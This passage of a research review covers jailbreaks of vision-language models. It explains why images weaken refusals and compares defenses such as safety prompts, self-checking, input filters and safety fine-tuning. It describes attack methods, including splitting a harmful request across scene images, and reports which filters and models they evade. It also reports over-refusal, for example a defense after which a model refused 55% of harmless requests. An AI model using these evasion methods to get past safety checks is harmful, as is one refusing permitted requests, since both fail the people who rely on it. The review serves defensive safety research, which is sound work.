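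A near-perfect refusal rate proves little on its own, because another fine-tuning method in the same comparison reached 100% by making the models refuse far more harmless requests too. The small loss of general ability rules out such a large increase here, but ordinary visual questions are a weak test of whether a model now refuses harmless requests that merely look dangerous.

The baseline refusal rate also differed between the two parts of the paper. LLaVA-1.5 refused 6 of the 972 requests with images in the analysis, but about 196 of the 772 held-out requests before the repair. Since the 772 come from the same set, the procedure for getting or scoring replies must have differed. The repair's effect is too large for this difference to explain, but the two sets of refusal rates aren't directly comparable.

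### Correlations in tokens and layers

Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how close Qwen2-VL's visual tokens, the vectors that represent parts of the image, came to the model's own vectors for unsafe concepts such as violence. The tokens lay further from those concepts in successful attacks than in failed ones. The gap was small in early layers and grew with depth. The researchers conclude that the danger signal from the image is too weak to trigger refusal.

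Successful and failed attacks also involved different images, so the gap could arise because the pictures in successful attacks were less obviously dangerous. Wang, Chen and colleagues did intervene, by adding unsafe-concept vectors to selected visual tokens, and report large falls in attack success. But their results for DeepSeek-VL are hard to accept as a test. Under each defense, the attack success rate is the same fraction of the undefended rate in every category and for every type of image, for example 30% for ShiftDC and 15.3% for Risk Awareness Injection. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce this pattern.

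For SceneSafetyBench, Wu and colleagues used the same 50 image-question pairs as in their behavioral test to measure how much closer the last token's representation was to refusal words than to compliance words at each layer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the requests that the model refused without a scene but answered with one looked much like the others in early layers. The two groups separated in the middle to late layers, most strongly in the final third. LLaVA-1.5-13B showed a similar pattern, but it still refused only about five requests, which left few for comparison.

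Late separation is partly unavoidable because the last layers determine the model's first word, so the lack of early separation is more informative. Wu and colleagues also found that they could not reliably predict which requests would flip from how widely the model's use of the image was spread or how much it shifted between pictures. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the measure of spread was 0.859 for flipped requests and 0.860 for the others. This suggests the failure depends less on where the model attends than on what later layers do with the information.

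For MMJailBench, Wang and colleagues compared Gemma 3 12B's internal representations for pictures of authorization documents and pictures of dangerous contexts. The two sets of representations grew further apart in deeper layers, most sharply at layer 42, and the difference had a consistent direction across all harm categories. At that layer, the model also gave less attention to the harmful words in a request when the request came with a document.

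Wang and colleagues see this as an internal explanation for why documents are effective. But because documents and scenes look very different, a model would represent them differently even if the difference had no effect on safety. The analysis doesn't compare either kind of picture with no image, and it includes no intervention.

Such correlations can mislead. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) found internal signals that identified harmful combinations of image and text almost perfectly, yet removing those signals either left most refusals in place or made the output incoherent.

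### Do text and images share safety neurons?

In *MMALIGNER*, a single direction controls refusal for both kinds of input. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten open models for shared safety neurons, individual activations that help cause refusals. They picked out neurons whose activity differed between refused harmful inputs and answered harmless ones, then set each neuron to its average value on harmless inputs to test whether this made refusal less likely. They repeated the search twice, each time switching off the neurons already found, because other neurons can take over their role.

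They found 48 to 130 safety neurons per model for text but only 0 to 9 for images. Switching off the text neurons lowered refusal of direct harmful requests by 43 points on average, while switching off the image neurons changed it by about 1 point. When a neutral question was paired with a harmful image, switching off the text neurons still lowered refusal by 20 points on average. Switching off the image neurons had no consistent effect, with changes ranging from a 7-point fall to a 24-point rise.

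The models seem to refuse harmful pictures partly through neurons that also handle harmful text, which fits the shift explanation. They may also have other safety mechanisms for images. Gemma 4 31B refused more than 90% of the harmful inputs used to search for image neurons, yet the search found none, so its refusals may depend on many neurons with small individual effects.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also report that text safety occupies about five directions in the representations and image safety at least 50. This evidence is weaker because removing as many as 100 text directions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered refusal by only 7 points, so those directions can't account for most text refusals.

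In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In two models that accept text, images and audio, they selected the neurons most active on harmful inputs of each kind, excluded those also highly active on harmless inputs, and kept the neurons common to all three kinds. On one set of requests with images, switching these neurons off raised the attack success rate from 29.7% to 52.1% for a Qwen model and from 33.7% to 50.5% for VITA. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it by at most 1 percentage point.

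The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Li, Zhang and colleagues paired every image with the same neutral question to isolate what the picture contributed, and looked for neurons specific to it. Yu and colleagues looked for neurons active across all kinds of input, which could include the text neurons that Li, Zhang and colleagues found to matter for pictures. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) also reports moderate overlap between safety neurons for image and text risks in a Qwen model. Tests that switch off the shared neurons are stronger evidence than overlap alone, which doesn't show that those neurons cause refusals.

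### From open models to closed ones

All these measurements require access to a model's activations, so they come from open models, most of them small. For closed models, Zhang and colleagues could measure only the replies. On their 972 paired requests, images lowered the refusal rate from 83.0% to 57.0% on GPT-5.4-mini and from 69.0% to 46.9% on Gemini 3 Flash. The open models show a similar fall, but either missing safety data or a shift in representations could cause it. A closed service may also use separate filters, which measurements inside an open model can't detect.

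These findings may partly carry over to closed models, because Li, Zhang and colleagues found the same imbalance between text and image neurons both in models released as natively multimodal and in those built by adding a vision encoder to an existing backbone. But the strength of the effect varied greatly. Switching off the text neurons lowered refusal of direct requests by 87 points on Qwen3-VL-2B and by only 8 on Qwen3.5-9B. Researchers can therefore use small open models to show that a mechanism is possible and to decide what to test in closed models, but not to determine how much of a closed model's failure the mechanism explains.

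## Trials of defenses and their costs

Several simple defenses can each cut the attack success rate in the 2024 benchmarks by more than half. They include a short instruction in the prompt, a check on the reply and training on a few thousand examples. Their drawbacks are harder to judge, because researchers usually measured the defended model's general ability but seldom counted the harmless requests it refused.

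### Safety prompts

The easiest defense is to add an instruction to the input. Liu and colleagues put one sentence before each MM-SafetyBench question, asking the model to refuse harmful questions and explain why. On the small, 168-question version of the benchmark, the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 77.3% to 15.7%. The prompt helped other models less, which Liu and colleagues attribute to those models' weaker ability to follow instructions.

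Part of this fall came from the benchmark's questions on politics and professional advice, many of which people would want answered. For the overall rate to be 15.7%, the model must now have declined more than half of these questions or answered them with the required disclaimers.

*AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a prompt meant to stop attacks without making the model too defensive. The static version asks the model to check the image for harmful words or objects, consider the image together with the instruction, and reply "I am sorry" if it finds a problem. Otherwise, the model should follow the instruction as usual.

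The fixed prompt worked poorly on legal, financial and medical questions, so its developers also built an adaptive version. A second language model rewrites the prompt each time the target model answers a harmful training example. The prompts that work go into a pool, and the system later picks the one that best suits each new input. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) notes that the system can leave the prompt out if an input resembles none of the harmful examples. One weakness is that the rewriting stops once the target model's reply contains a stock phrase such as "I am sorry", even if the rest is harmful.

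*MMJ-Bench* (2024) provides a separate test on six open models. The average success rate of the MM-SafetyBench attack fell from 22.2% to 3.5% with the fixed prompt and 2.0% with the adaptive one. Most of the benefit therefore came from the fixed prompt, which did better than the adaptive one on LLaVA-1.6 (0.5% against 2.9%). These rates aren't comparable with Liu and colleagues' results, since the attack's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 without a defense was only 27% in this test.

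### Checks on the reply

MLLM-Protector, which Pi and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds two trained components after the multimodal model, one to detect harmful replies and one to rewrite them. According to Liu and colleagues, it lowered the attack success rate on a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model from 72.1% to 26.1% on the full MM-SafetyBench. They suggest that their safety prompt is about as effective, but they tested it only on the small version of the benchmark. Wang, Liu and colleagues point out that MLLM-Protector needs a large amount of training data and makes replies slower.

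Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, avoid the extra training by having the multimodal model check itself. They had found that LLaVA-1.5-7B could tell safe replies from unsafe ones with over 95% accuracy, even with the image present. They had also found that models which answered harmful requests with a picture refused almost all of them without it. Their method, ECSO, combines the two findings:

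1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. It judges whether its own answer is harmful. If not, the user gets that answer.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model describes the image in words, focusing on what the request asks about.
4. It answers again from the description alone, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

In the last step, the backbone receives only text, so the refusals it learned from text should apply. On the eight plainly harmful scenarios of MM-SafetyBench, ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless replies from 48.8% to 86.4% when the image combined a picture with words. (The paper's text gives the starting figure as 32.1%, but its results for the eight scenarios average 48.8%.)

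The backbone's own refusals can't explain the whole gain. When the questions were plain text, only 81.9% of replies were harmless. For malware questions, the figure was 47.7%, compared with 84.1% under ECSO. Gou and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction in the last step, so ECSO is partly a safety prompt.

"Eyes Closed, Safety On" reports that its defense, ECSO, preserves performance on common benchmarks. This is plausible because any answer that passes the safety check reaches the user unchanged. The main drawback is extra computation, since every request needs at least two runs of the model and a request with a flagged answer needs four.

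### Filters on the input

A service can also screen requests before they reach the model. Wu and colleagues tested three existing filters against an attack they designed. The attack splits a harmful request into narrower questions, pairs each with its own scene, and merges the answers. Without filters, it succeeded on all 50 test requests to Qwen3-VL-8B.

- Llama Guard 3, which classifies text, flagged only three questions across the 50 attacks. Removing them lowered the success rate to 98%.
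- A detector in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which looks for improbable strings of text, flagged nothing.
- ShieldGemma, which classifies images, blocked 148 of the 398 scenes, or 37%.

The attack was an unusually hard test for the text filters because it spreads the harmful purpose over several questions. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well the filters catch a harmful request typed out in full.

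The 37% figure is also hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues don't report how many attacks succeeded after the blocking. Each attack used about eight scenes. A service might stop many attacks if it rejected the whole series after one blocked image, but it would stop fewer if it dropped only the blocked images. In a separate test with all the scenes removed, the attack still succeeded on 42% of requests to Qwen3-VL-8B. Wu and colleagues also don't report a false-alarm rate for harmless pictures.

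Even accurate filters cannot recognize when a question and a picture are harmful only in combination if they check text and images separately. To stop such a pair, either the text filter has to block the question with every picture, or the image filter has to block the picture with every question. A question like "How do I use this?" is harmless with most pictures, so blocking it would affect many ordinary users.

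A filter that receives both the text and the image avoids this limit in principle, but it also has to understand how they relate. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested three judge models on replies to requests that combined harmless-sounding text with an image that made the request risky. Of 100 unsafe replies, the text-only Llama Guard 3 recognized none. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which also receives the image, recognized five, and GPT-4o with detailed instructions recognized 84.

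### Training with images

Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 2,286 examples, alternating harmful requests with similar harmless ones. In some pairs, the image was the same and only the instruction changed, so the model could not rely on suspicious words alone to decide when to refuse. Fine-tuning reduced the success rate of HADES without optimized noise from 79.2% to 6.7%. With the noise, which was absent from the training examples, the rate fell from 89.5% to 5.1%.

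The training and test requests came from different halves of the HADES dataset, but both used the same five categories and the same method of making images. The trial therefore shows that the model learned to resist HADES, but not how well it would resist other attacks.

The model's score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general visual ability, dropped from 63.4 to 57.9. That 9% loss matters for a defense against one attack, though Li and colleagues call it insignificant. They also trained the model to refuse to describe harmful pictures, which would be a drawback for a content moderator or a blind user.

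VLGuard, a training set by Zong and colleagues (2024), is broader. It has about 2,000 safety examples with images and 1,000 ordinary ones. Hu and colleagues compared models trained on it with models trained on the same number of text-only examples. The first three columns of results below give the percentage of safe replies, and the last gives the score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability.

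| Model and training | FigStep dataset | MM-SafetyBench, both images | VLSBench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 50.6% | 20.1% | 6.6% | 29.8 |
| With VLGuard | 99.2% | 90.9% | 21.3% | 25.8 |
| With text-only examples | 96.4% | 52.9% | 14.0% | 30.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 87.2% | 22.9% | 13.8% | 53.8 |
| With VLGuard | 100% | 93.3% | 78.4% | 30.3 |
| With text-only examples | 98.8% | 75.4% | 67.4% | 46.5 |

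Zong and colleagues claim in their title that safety comes at "(almost) no cost". That is roughly true of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which lost four points on MM-Vet and none on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, but Qwen2-VL-7B lost more than 23 points on MM-Vet and three on MMMU. Hu and colleagues used an officially released VLGuard version of LLaVA but trained the Qwen model themselves, so their training settings may account for some of Qwen's losses.

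Later training methods may be cheaper, as MMALIGNER's near-perfect refusal rates came with only a small loss of general ability.

### Whether text-only training is enough

Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) questioned whether safety training needs images at all. Their method, textual unlearning, trains a multimodal model on text alone by minimizing

L = −0.5 · L_harm + L_safe + L_KL

where L_harm is the model's loss on harmful replies to harmful requests, L_safe its loss on safe replies to the same requests, and L_KL a measure of how far its predictions on ordinary text have moved from the original model's. The minus sign makes harmful replies less likely. They found that this worked better than fine-tuning on images and text, and needed less data and computation.

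Hu and colleagues argue that such results reflect a flaw in the benchmarks. If the typed text already states the harm, a model can refuse without understanding the image. They call this visual safety information leakage, and define it as a case where a judge reaches the same verdict on an unsafe pair with or without the image:

J(text, image) = J(text) = unsafe

In four popular datasets, the share of pairs judged harmful exceeded the share in which the text alone was also harmful by less than one percentage point. However, the judge was Llama Guard 3 Vision, which had recognized only five of the 100 unsafe replies in the test described above. A judge that misses harm in images will miss harmful pairs whose text alone is harmless, and those are the pairs that would count against the leak. The check with GPT-4o is more convincing, and it found gaps of up to five points, with the text alone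 still harmful in at least 92% of the harmful pairs.

One of the four datasets came from FigStep, whose attack uses an innocuous typed instruction. Hu and colleagues' example from this dataset repeats the image's harmful words in the typed text, so they apparently tested the dataset's original questions instead of the attack. If so, their result for this dataset is not a finding about the FigStep attack.

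Hu and colleagues say that MM-SafetyBench, which wasn't among the four, suffers less from the leak, as one would expect since its attack removes the key phrase from the text. Text-only training did fall behind VLGuard there. With both images, it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe replies from 20.1% to 52.9%, compared with 90.9% for VLGuard. The simpler reason Hu and colleagues suggest for this gap is that most MM-SafetyBench questions begin with a phrase like "the image shows", which never appears in the text-only training data.

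VLSBench is a set of 2,241 image-text pairs built to close the leak. GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests so that the text sounded harmless, and then GPT-4o and human reviewers removed mismatched or safe pairs. A reply counts as safe if it refuses or gives a suitable warning.

Text-only training again did worse than training on VLGuard, but the two training sets differed in more than images. A better comparison used the same data with and without its images. This was preference data, which trains a model to favor one reply over another. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe replies to 27.0% of VLSBench requests after training with the images and 14.0% after training without them. On the older benchmarks, the two versions were closer, at 96.6% and 90.6% on FigStep and 99.9% and 98.0% on VLSafe.

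These results support the claim that images add something text can't replace, but text-only training also helped. On Qwen2-VL-7B, it raised the share of safe replies on VLSBench from 13.8% to 67.4%, more than four fifths of VLGuard's improvement. A model that understands images better may also be better at applying what it learned from text.

In Hu and colleagues' tests, textual unlearning made LLaVA-1.5-7B respond safely to more than 99% of requests in two benchmarks, but the model's MM-Vet score fell from 29.8 to zero because it kept repeating itself. They used the original paper's default weights, although other training choices could have contributed to this failure. A related unlearning method preserved most of the model's ability, with an MM-Vet score of 26.7, but reached only 11.7% on VLSBench.

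VLSBench is also hard for defenses that need no training. A prompt asking for step-by-step safety reasoning raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe replies from 6.6% to 44.5%, leaving more than half unsafe. On a sample of 200 requests, replacing images with written descriptions, the idea behind ECSO, raised the share of safe replies from 16.0% to 22.5% on Qwen2-VL-7B but lowered it from 17.0% to 11.5% on InternVL2.5-8B. This wasn't a full test of ECSO, since it left out the self-check and the instruction to be ethical.

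### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. General ability tests can easily miss it because few of their questions look dangerous. A model can keep its score on questions about charts and street scenes while refusing to explain the warning label on a bottle of bleach.

Among the trained defenses, the clearest measured example of over-refusal is Shayegani and colleagues' safety training on object coordinates, after which the model refused 55% of harmless requests.

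MM-SafetyBench can obscure this drawback because its scoring favors caution on ordinary advice. In Hu and colleagues' test with typographic images, the VLGuard version of LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe replies to 95.2% of the 1,680 questions. Since 708 of the questions concern politics or professional advice, the model must have declined or added disclaimers on at least 88% of those 708. Some of that caution may be welcome, but the benchmark counts all of it as an improvement.

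VLSBench has a similar limitation because it contains no harmless pairs for comparison, so a model could get a perfect score by attaching a warning to every reply. It does distinguish warnings from refusals. After VLGuard training, Qwen2-VL-7B warned the user in 62.8% of cases and refused in 15.6%, which suggests that much of the added safety need not come from refusing.

Better tests of excessive refusal exist. MOSSBench focuses on harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, and MSSBench pairs each instruction with a safe picture and an unsafe one. Hu and colleagues describe both but didn't run their trained models on either.

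### Attackers who adapt

The results above all come from attacks fixed in advance. AdaShield's "adaptive" version adapts the defense to the input, and Wang, Liu and colleagues evaluated it on two standard attacks, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. An adaptive attacker would know about the defense and keep changing the attack until it worked.

This matters most for defenses trained on examples of the attack they were later tested on. Li and colleagues showed that their fine-tuned model resisted HADES images with optimized noise, but they don't report computing new noise against that model. The attack's 5.1% success rate may therefore be low partly because the noise worked better against the original model than the fine-tuned one.

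Wu and colleagues didn't design their scene attack to evade particular filters, but the text filters still caught almost none of it. Checks on replies could also miss an attack that splits a request into parts, since each answer may look harmless. Wu and colleagues tested only input filters, so it is unknown how well ECSO or MLLM-Protector would handle such an attack.

A defense that stops one attack may offer little protection against an attacker who can switch to another existing method. On Claude Haiku 4.5, each of the four versions of the MML attack succeeded on at most 11.7% of requests, but FigStep succeeded on 33.3% and the scene attack on 65.3%.
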